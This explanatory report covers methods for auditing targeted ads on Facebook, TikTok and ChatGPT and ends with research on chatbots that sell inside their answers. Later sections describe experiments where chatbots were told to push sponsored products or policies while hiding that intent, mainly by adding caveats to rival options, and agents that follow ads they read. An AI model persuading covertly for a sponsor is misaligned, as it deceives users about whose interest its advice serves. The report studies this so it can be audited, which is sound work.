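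They then examined the targeting that Meta had published for more than 22,000 accounts advertising on politics before the 2022 US midterms. Advertisers on both sides had spent millions of dollars on ads that used strongly skewed interests to include or exclude people. This is good evidence that withdrawing the explicit categories did not end political and racial targeting. It is weaker evidence of any one advertiser's motives, since a candidate promoting a concert has an ordinary reason to choose country music fans. It is harder to find such a reason when a campaign picks ten unrelated interests with the same skew.

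Meta publishes targeting data only for political and social issue ads, so its explanations to volunteers of why they saw an ad are useful for auditing other kinds. If a lender targets a commercial ad at an interest that is a proxy for race, the explanation on a volunteer's screen may be the only record of that choice that outsiders can see. An auditor can then look up how much the interest skews by race, if someone has measured it recently.

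### What exposure comparisons can establish

When explanations fail, the auditor can compare how many people in each group saw the ad. The basic problem is the number of volunteers needed. If a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another sees the ad, the number of people required in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The auditor needs about 430 people in each group to distinguish exposure of 10% from 5%. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 in each group, even though one group is still twice as likely to see the ad.

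Few ads reach close to 10% of a panel. The most widely seen ad in ProPublica's 2018 panel reached only 4% of its members. A comparison between groups will therefore be inconclusive for most single ads. Pooling the versions of an ad that share a headline raises the percentages and makes the comparison more feasible.

An auditor can also find targeting that isn't there. If she tests 1,000 ads for a difference between men and women, about 50 will show one at the 5% significance level even if every ad reached both equally. To guard against this, she can look for patterns in one half of the volunteers and check them in the other half, or decide which campaigns to test before opening the data.

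A large difference in exposure can also arise without targeting. Suppose older volunteers scroll past 400 ads in a week and younger ones past 200, and the hospital ad appears at random in one of every 3,900 ad slots. About 10% of the older group will see it and 5% of the younger group, because the older volunteers spend longer on Facebook. Counting exposures per 1,000 ads recorded removes the difference, giving a rate of 0.26 in both groups. The correction is imperfect because heavy users also give the platform more data for predicting what they will click.

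Correlated traits cause a similar confusion. In the invented example below, the ad reaches 15% of people of any age who live near the hospital and 2.5% of people of any age who don't.

| Volunteers | Near the hospital | Saw the ad | Elsewhere | Saw the ad | Overall exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 aged over 50 | 300 | 45 | 200 | 5 | 10% |
| 500 aged 50 or under | 100 | 15 | 400 | 10 | 5% |

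Comparing volunteers with their neighbours shows no difference by age, although an auditor looking only at the last column would conclude that Marsh had targeted older people. The auditor can make this correction only for traits in the volunteers' profiles, and a platform may be choosing who sees an ad based on something no questionnaire asks about, such as a recent search for a care home.

Even a perfectly adjusted comparison can't show whether a difference came from Marsh's targeting or from Facebook's delivery.

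### When everyone receives a different version

Suppose the campaign uses AI to write a separate message for each of a million people. ProPublica had 16,000 volunteers among 200 million users, or one for every 12,500 people. At that rate, about 80 volunteers would receive a message, and the archive would hold about 80 versions, each seen once. With only one known viewer per version, researchers could not compare the versions' audiences.

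The auditor therefore has to analyse the campaign as a whole rather than each ad separately. She groups the 80 messages by sponsor and link, and coders record the features of each message without knowing who received it. They might note whether it mentions emergency care, jobs or taxes, and whether it tries to frighten the reader. Enough volunteers will then have seen each feature to compare groups. If the 80 volunteers split evenly into two age groups, the auditor has a fair chance of detecting a theme that appears in 50% of one group's messages and 20% of the other's, which takes about 36 people per group. She would probably miss a difference between 30% and 20%, which takes about 290 per group.

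Suppose 20 of the 40 older volunteers received a message about emergency care, compared with 8 of the 40 younger ones. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can randomly shuffle the ages among the 80 messages several thousand times and count how often a gap at least as large appears. In this example, it would appear in about one shuffle in 100. This test is needed because a language model asked for a million versions of a message will vary the wording even if it has no information about the readers.

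This still only detects tailoring by group. To look for tailoring to the individual, the auditor needs several messages per person. If each volunteer receives five over a month, the auditor can test whether one person's messages are more like each other than like those sent to other people of the same age, sex and area. A positive result would suggest that the campaign keeps a profile of each person, or that it assigned people to a style at random and kept them there, but the auditor can't tell which from the messages alone.

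### Bought ads, test accounts and AI agents

Researchers need a second method to separate the advertiser's choice of audience from the platform's. The best is to buy paired ads, as Ali and colleagues did. The researchers set the same audience, budget and timing for both ads, so any difference in who sees them must come from the platform or from how people respond. The viewers are real people, and the platform reports them in the thousands, so small samples are rarely a problem.

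When researchers buy ads themselves, they can't copy the real advertiser's contact lists or account history, although Ali and colleagues got similar results from a second account. Their ads also show political messages to people who haven't agreed to take part. Ali and colleagues limited the possible harm by giving both sides roughly the same number of ads and equal budgets. In the EU, where Meta and Google no longer accept political ads, researchers would have to use pairs of non-political ads.

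With scripted test accounts, researchers control the user instead of the ad. *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used 56 automated TikTok accounts to scroll through about 80,000 videos, of which 30% were ads. In one of its two studies, 24 accounts ran on phones costing from $80 to about $1,000, and their supposed owners were aged 26 or 46 and had male or female names. The researchers found some evidence that the most expensive phone received the fewest ads and the cheapest received the largest discounts.

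The researchers made every account in duplicate, with the same age, name and behaviour. This precaution is valuable because even identical accounts see different videos, so a difference between cheap and expensive phones means little unless it is larger than the difference between duplicates. But TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone. The discounts shown on the cheapest phone could have come from shops targeting its owners, from TikTok's software, or from both, and researchers cannot tell which from a test account.

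When no one has paid the platform to show a promotional post, the platform has no targeting request to follow, so a match between the post and the viewer's interests points to its recommendation system. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pairing a minor with an adult who had the same interests. Of the 7,095 videos shown, 1,346 contained some form of advertising. The minors received few ads bought through TikTok's advertising system, and, as EU law requires, those ads did not follow their interests. Promotional posts that brands and influencers published without buying ads from TikTok did follow the minors' interests, five to eight times more strongly than the bought ads followed the adults' interests. Three pairs are too few to say how large the effect is for teenagers in general.

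Scripted accounts are the least realistic. Those in the phone study interacted with one video in ten, chosen at random, and commented only in emojis. TikTok also blocked the account that was meant to follow other users from doing so. An AI agent can read each post and react as its assigned character would, so its history is more believable. In the 2024 audit of X, Morosini and colleagues gave 14 characters 80 accounts each. Changing the age, gender or location that X could see made almost no difference on average. It did change what particular characters received, but in different directions, so an audit that combined all the characters would have missed the effect.

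Accounts run by AI agents are more lifelike than scripted ones, but they are no better at separating the advertiser's choices from the platform's, because they too reveal only which ads were delivered. Both kinds of account lack the years of purchases, friendships and web browsing that make a real person worth targeting. An AI agent may also react to a persuasive message quite differently from the voter it imitates, and the platform will then learn from the wrong reactions.

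The methods work best in sequence. Suppose volunteers over 50 see Marsh's message about emergency care more often than younger neighbours who use Facebook just as much. The auditor can buy two ads, one about emergency care and one about jobs, and aim both at all adults in the area. If Facebook shows the emergency care ad mostly to older people, Facebook's delivery software alone could have produced the pattern. If it delivers both ads evenly, Marsh's targeting is the more likely cause, though her campaign's account may have a history that the auditor's lacks, which could also affect delivery.

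### The least evidence for each claim

The table assumes that the platform has not given the auditor its internal records, except where no other evidence would be enough.

| Claim about targeting | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The advertiser used a certain criterion | One ad explanation that lists it as definite, not as a possible reason |
| The advertiser used no other criterion | The full targeting request; an explanation is not enough |
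| The advertiser used a proxy for race or politics | The criterion, plus a recent measurement of its skew |
| The advertiser meant to reach that group | Several unrelated criteria with the same skew, or the campaign's own documents |
| One group was more likely to see the ad | Linked records from about 430 people per group for 10% against 5%, or 4,700 for 1% against 0.5% |
| The difference was not due to time online or another known trait | The same comparison among people who match on those points |
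| The platform reacts to a user's age, gender or phone | Accounts that differ only in that trait, with duplicates to measure chance |
| The platform can skew delivery of this kind of ad | Paired ads bought with the same audience, budget and timing |
| The platform skewed delivery of this particular campaign | The targeting request and the platform's delivery records |
| The campaign wrote differently for different groups | Dozens of messages from each group, with a difference that random shuffling rarely produces |
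| The campaign wrote for one individual | The profile and instructions given to the AI, or strong hints from several messages per person |

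## Collecting ads and persuasion inside chatbots

Facebook shows one ad to thousands of people, so an auditor can ask who saw it. ChatGPT chooses an ad partly by what the user has been discussing, and when a chatbot recommends a product in its answer, it words the recommendation for that user alone. Volunteers can copy both from their screens, but auditors can learn less from these copies than from copies of Facebook ads.

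### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are for adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and people on the Free plan can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. US advertisers can also reach people who have not logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

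By the end of August, advertisers could buy ChatGPT ads in more than 40 countries, and the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience in October at 1.2 billion people a week, but that includes subscribers to the more expensive plans, who see no ads. If a project recruits AI enthusiasts, many of its volunteers may therefore have no ads to collect.

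OpenAI's rules mostly keep politics out of its ads. The company announced in February that ads could not appear near conversations about politics, health or mental health. Its *Ad policies* limited the initial rollout mainly to consumer categories such as household goods, local services and travel, and restricted or disallowed everything else. Ellen Marsh's hospital ad falls outside those consumer categories. A group with a political message could still try to place it in an ad for a book or an online course, much as undeclared political ads went undetected on Facebook.

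The rules also change quickly. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that when OpenAI began allowing some health and finance ads in August, it had changed its rules four times since March. An auditor should save a dated copy of the rules every week, because an ad that breaks them in June may be allowed in September.

### How a conversation attracts an ad

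An advertiser gives OpenAI a card with a title of up to 50 characters, a description of up to 100 and a picture. The advertiser can also add "context hints", short notes on what it offers, who might want it and when. Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026) explain in *CHO-Bench* that ChatGPT uses the conversation, the cards and the hints to rank the ads, and that the best candidates enter an auction. The user sees the winning card below the answer but never sees the hints.

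Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system infers what users want from several messages. An ad may therefore depend more on a user's first question than on the latest one. Depending on users' country and settings, OpenAI may also use their past chats and the ads they have clicked or hidden.

OpenAI weights the auction by relevance and charges a "second price". In the textbook version:

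score = bid × relevance to the conversation

Suppose a meal-kit company bids $1 with a relevance of 0.8, and a gym bids $2 with a relevance of 0.3. The scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the meal-kit company wins. It pays only the 75 cents (0.6 / 0.8) needed to match the gym's score.

Zhang and colleagues report that when a user asked "How can I build muscle?", ChatGPT showed ads for workout services, fitness equipment and meal delivery. Ads for HelloFresh, a meal-kit company, also appeared beside questions about recipes, cooking and nutrition. Someone who had these questions as well as the HelloFresh card could start to guess what the company's hints contained, whereas the card alone would show only that the company advertises in ChatGPT.

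The hints are probably worth a lot to advertisers. Zhang and colleagues added AI-written hints to one ad at a time and left its competitors without any. On average, the hints moved the ad up 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the dataset and the kind of hint, and raised its chance of ranking first by 5 to 14 percentage points. The researchers used their own ranking systems because OpenAI's is not public. The gains might also shrink once every advertiser writes good hints.

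OpenAI tells advertisers how many people saw and clicked their ads but does not give them the chats. But if a company writes targeting hints only for people arranging care for an elderly parent and gives that ad its own web link, it can infer what most visitors from that link were discussing.

Users can open "About this ad" in ChatGPT to see who paid for an ad and why they are seeing it, according to Adthena's *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026). A collector should copy this explanation with every ad. Researchers could check its accuracy as Andreou and colleagues checked Facebook's ad explanations, by buying ads with known hints and asking volunteers what explanation they got.

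In August, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Manager* listed reports of ads that switched advertisers while loading and ads with AI-written descriptive headings. A collector that copies the page too early could record the wrong sponsor. It should also store the heading separately from the advertiser's words, since the AI may word the heading differently for another user.

### Who keeps a record of the ads

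PromptAds is a free Chrome extension whose developers complained at launch that ChatGPT "sells ads in 40 countries but publishes no ad library" (Product Hunt's *PromptAds*). The extension logs each ad's advertiser, content, format and destination. Users can choose to add the ads they see to a public European library, and the extension never shares their conversations, according to the Chrome Web Store's *PromptAds* listing.

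PromptAds also collects ads from volunteers, but its developers built it for marketers and agencies, who may spend much of their time asking ChatGPT commercial questions to see which ads their competitors are buying. The ads they collect could be a good guide to who advertises but a poor one to what ordinary users see.

Researchers have few other collections to use. Zhang and colleagues took their American ads from an academic audit, described below, that used test accounts. For India, they combined two public ad libraries and had only 67 different ads after cleaning.

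The EU's Digital Services Act should lead to an official library of ChatGPT ads. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). If OpenAI treats context hints as part of the targeting it must disclose, the library will give auditors information that volunteers can't collect. It won't include the conversations that prompted the ads.

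The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* identifies a possible gap in the same law. The law bans online platforms from using sensitive personal data to profile people for ads, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the ban may not apply to it.

### What 91 test accounts found

In August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit of ads in the US version of ChatGPT. They created 91 test accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, and used 335 prompts to hold 127,801 conversations. The accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about 28 ads per 1,000 conversations. Retailers and information companies accounted for roughly 57% of the ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

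Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so for a neighbourhood that is $50,000 richer, the odds are multiplied by 0.98^50, or about 0.36. If an account in the poorer neighbourhood got an ad in 4% of its conversations, one in the richer neighbourhood would get an ad in about 1.5%. The 0.98 is rounded and could be any value from 0.975 to 0.985, so the multiplier for $50,000 could be anything from 0.28 to 0.47.

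The researchers found no statistically significant link between race and ads, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question. They also stressed that they could not explain the income pattern. Communicate Online mentions possible causes, including advertisers' targeting, the commercial value of different audiences and differences between the accounts' conversations. Income varied only across 91 accounts, so the sample for studying income is smaller than the number of conversations.

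### What volunteers would add, and what they would have to reveal

Volunteers would have the real histories that test accounts lack, such as two years of chats about a mother's illness, a kitchen renovation and a tight budget. Some would also be in the "custom audiences" that OpenAI now offers advertisers. On other platforms, these are often lists of existing customers.

At the rate in the audit, 500 volunteers who each had ten conversations a week would collect about 140 ads a week. They might collect many more, because the rate depends heavily on the topic. In September, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported on ads shown to US desktop users.

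Volunteers would have to reveal much more to collect ads from chatbots than they do on Facebook. PromptAds protects them by leaving out the conversation, but the conversation is the main reason ChatGPT shows a particular ad. As a compromise, software on the volunteer's computer could send a broad topic, such as "care of an elderly relative", along with the ad. Researchers could then find out which topics HelloFresh ads appear with, but they couldn't explain an ad prompted by a chat three weeks earlier.

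Auditors can test the effect of that history without seeing it. OpenAI lets users decide whether past chats and memory may influence their ads. Volunteers could turn the setting on or off each week at random and send auditors only the ads and the conversation topics. If ads for home care appear more often beside unrelated conversations when the setting is on, stored history, such as the chat about the mother, is probably the reason.

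Some advertising rules are better tested with test accounts than with volunteers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* that OpenAI tries to keep ads away from people who are grieving, lonely or in serious financial trouble, and that its guardrails also apply to the visual ads it announced for image generation. To prove that an ad reached a grieving user, a volunteer would have to share a conversation about the death, whereas a test account can describe an invented one.

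### When the answer itself does the selling

ChatGPT's ads appear separately from the answer, and OpenAI says they do not influence it. The separation is less clear in other products. Qiu and Mei found in the companies' documentation that Microsoft's Copilot introduces an ad with an "ad voice", a passage explaining how the ad relates to the conversation, and that Google can place ads within its AI summaries in some markets. A chatbot instructed to sell a product can go further and promote it in its own advice.

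In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well chatbots persuade people to choose sponsored products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

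The last column below measures how accurately participants could name the promoted books afterwards, as the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
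| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled it. The warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but still far more than placement alone did, and hardly anyone could say which books it had favoured.

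The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, with new participants, so comparisons between the earlier and later versions are slightly weaker evidence than a single randomised experiment would give. The stakes were also low. Participants could keep the book or take $1, and in every version most took the dollar. People may resist persuasion more when choosing a mortgage, although a real advertiser would match products to customers instead of promoting books at random.

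Much of the chatbots' persuasion consisted of criticising the alternatives. In the openly persuasive version, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they attached caveats to unsponsored books far more often. Those caveats were the tactic most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The association may not be causal, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. But it gives collectors a practical reason to save the whole answer, including what the chatbot wrote about products it did not recommend.

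Auditors can't rely on volunteers to report the persuasion. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. A collection tool that relied on a "report this" button would miss most cases, and more still as the chatbot became subtler.

### Telling people what the chatbot has been told to do

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was given the fact-heavy prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments.

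Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by 6.3 points in a third group that saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions did add information, but the experiment can't show whether people reacted to the persuasive purpose, the method or the attempt at secrecy.

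The book buyers also knew that the chatbot would promote certain products, but this barely helped them, and it is unclear why. Reading the exact instructions may be more effective than a general warning, or people may be more suspicious of a political campaign than of a bookshop. Nobody has compared the two kinds of disclosure in the same experiment.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a company could publish misleading instructions for its chatbot, and conclude that such disclosures should be binding and auditable. A volunteer could copy the disclosure from her screen, but this would not prove that the chatbot had received those instructions.

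### Why a copy of the screen is not enough

Suppose a volunteer living near Ellen Marsh's hospital asks an online shop's chatbot which alarm pendant to buy for her 84-year-old mother, now that the local emergency room is closing. The chatbot recommends Pendant A in a warm 90-word paragraph and gives Pendant B two short sentences, one of them a warning about the monthly fee. The volunteer's browser extension saves the whole exchange.

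The answer resembles the sales tactics in the book experiment, but several innocent causes could have produced it. The shop may have given the chatbot hidden instructions to favour A because the manufacturer pays for it, or to recommend only what is in stock. The chatbot may also have stored a note from an earlier visit that the mother keeps forgetting to charge things, which would make the one-sided answer good advice because A has the longer battery life.

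The shop may also have switched to a different model that morning. Most chatbot answers depend partly on chance, because the model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. The same question asked a minute later might have produced a recommendation for B.

Other influences may never appear on the user's screen. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that supply ads to AI agents, which are chatbots that can use outside tools. An agent could read such an ad, follow its suggestion and show the user only the resulting advice.

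An auditor can't separate these causes from a single copy. Suppose the chatbot recommends A 60% of the time when the manufacturer has paid and 30% of the time when it hasn't. If the auditor starts with even odds of a payment, one recommendation of A raises the probability to only 67%. More volunteers won't help as much as they would with a Facebook ad, because each will have a different mother, a different question and a different stored history.

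### Asking the question again

Repeating the question is the easiest way to account for random variation in a chatbot's answers. An auditor needs about 40 answers under each of two conditions to distinguish 60% from 30%, by the formula used earlier for comparing groups. Software can collect those in an afternoon. It should use a fresh account each time, so that earlier attempts do not affect the answer, and alternate between the conditions, so that a change of model affects both equally.

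Finding the right second condition is hard. The auditor can ask the shop's chatbot 40 times, then ask the underlying model 40 times through its developer interface, without the shop's instructions. A large difference shows that something the shop added matters, but the instruction about stock could have caused it as easily as a payment. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most earlier research in this area used researchers' own questions and developer interfaces. Tests run through a developer interface leave out whatever the shop adds.

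There may also be no neutral model to compare with. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't tell whether a company has adjusted its answers to favour a product unless they have access to its training data and methods. If the preference for A came from training, both sets of 40 answers would contain it, so comparing them would not reveal it.

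Small changes in wording can also overturn the result. In earlier research, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently encouraged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user prompt of thirty tokens, or about twenty words, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. An auditor who tidies up the volunteer's question, or asks for the answer in a table to make coding easier, could remove the bias she is looking for.

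The auditor can test the chatbot's memory in the same way if the volunteer agrees to share it. She copies the notes the chatbot has stored about her, and the auditor gives them to a test account. If A appears in 24 of 40 answers with the notes and 12 of 40 without them, the notes account for the difference, whatever the shop's instructions are. She has to copy the notes on the day of the conversation, because the chatbot may have rewritten them by the following month. The test is incomplete if the chatbot also searches old conversations.

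| Evidence | What it can recover | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Screen copy | The answer, the ad, its label and its explanation | Why this answer or ad appeared |
| Repeated questions | How often the chatbot recommends each product now | How it behaved last month, and whether anyone paid |
| Donated chat history | Both sides of the conversation, and earlier chats | Hidden instructions and material read from outside tools |
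| Stored memories | Personal details that may have shaped the answer | Which of them the chatbot used |
| Provider's logs | The complete input, exact model, competing ads and bids | Payments made outside the system |

Only the provider's logs can show what the model received that day. For an ad, they can also show the hints, the competing advertisers and the scores. For a recommendation, they can show whether the shop's instructions mentioned Pendant A. The shop and its model supplier may each hold part of that record, so a request to only one could miss the explanation.

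If companies have withheld a sponsor's instructions from randomly chosen users, they may have the comparison that Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence requires. OpenAI is working with measurement firms on experiments that compare regions to measure how many sales its ads cause.

### Are donated chats better evidence than ads?

Donated chats include the user's messages, which clearly makes them richer than a collection of ads in one respect. In the book experiment, the openly persuasive chatbots personalised their descriptions of sponsored books 65 percentage points more often than those of other books. An auditor reading only the answers might see a thriller described as "perfect for your long commute" and not know whether the reader had mentioned a commute.

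Having the user's side of the conversation also lets an auditor run it again. She can send the volunteer's exact first message to the chatbot 40 times, which she can't do with a Facebook ad. Later messages are harder to repeat because they may depend on the chatbot's earlier answers. For example, "Is the fee really that high?" makes no sense after an answer that never mentioned a fee. The auditor can avoid this by giving the model the original first message and answer, then resending only the second message, though a shop's own chatbot may not allow it.

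But the same detail makes chats harder to compare. If 400 volunteers see one ad, an auditor can compare their ages, towns and politics. When volunteers ask a chatbot about alarm pendants, each asks a different question, so a difference between the answers given to older and younger people may come entirely from what they asked. Even a collection of donated chats as large as InVivoGPT may contain only a handful about any one product.

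Chats are also weaker evidence of who is behind the message. A labelled ad names a sponsor, whom auditors can at least ask about it. The paragraph praising Pendant A names nobody, and the donated history would look the same whether the manufacturer had paid for the praise or the model had recommended the pendant only for its longer battery life. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) describes such outputs as lacking clear provenance, and the user's half of the conversation does not supply it.

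It is therefore most useful to ask for the least private material first. All the volunteers can send their ads, the explanations and a broad topic. If several of them report that the shop's chatbot keeps recommending Pendant A, the auditor can repeat a neutral version of the question from test accounts. She then needs complete conversations and stored memories only from the few people who got answers that the test accounts don't reproduce.
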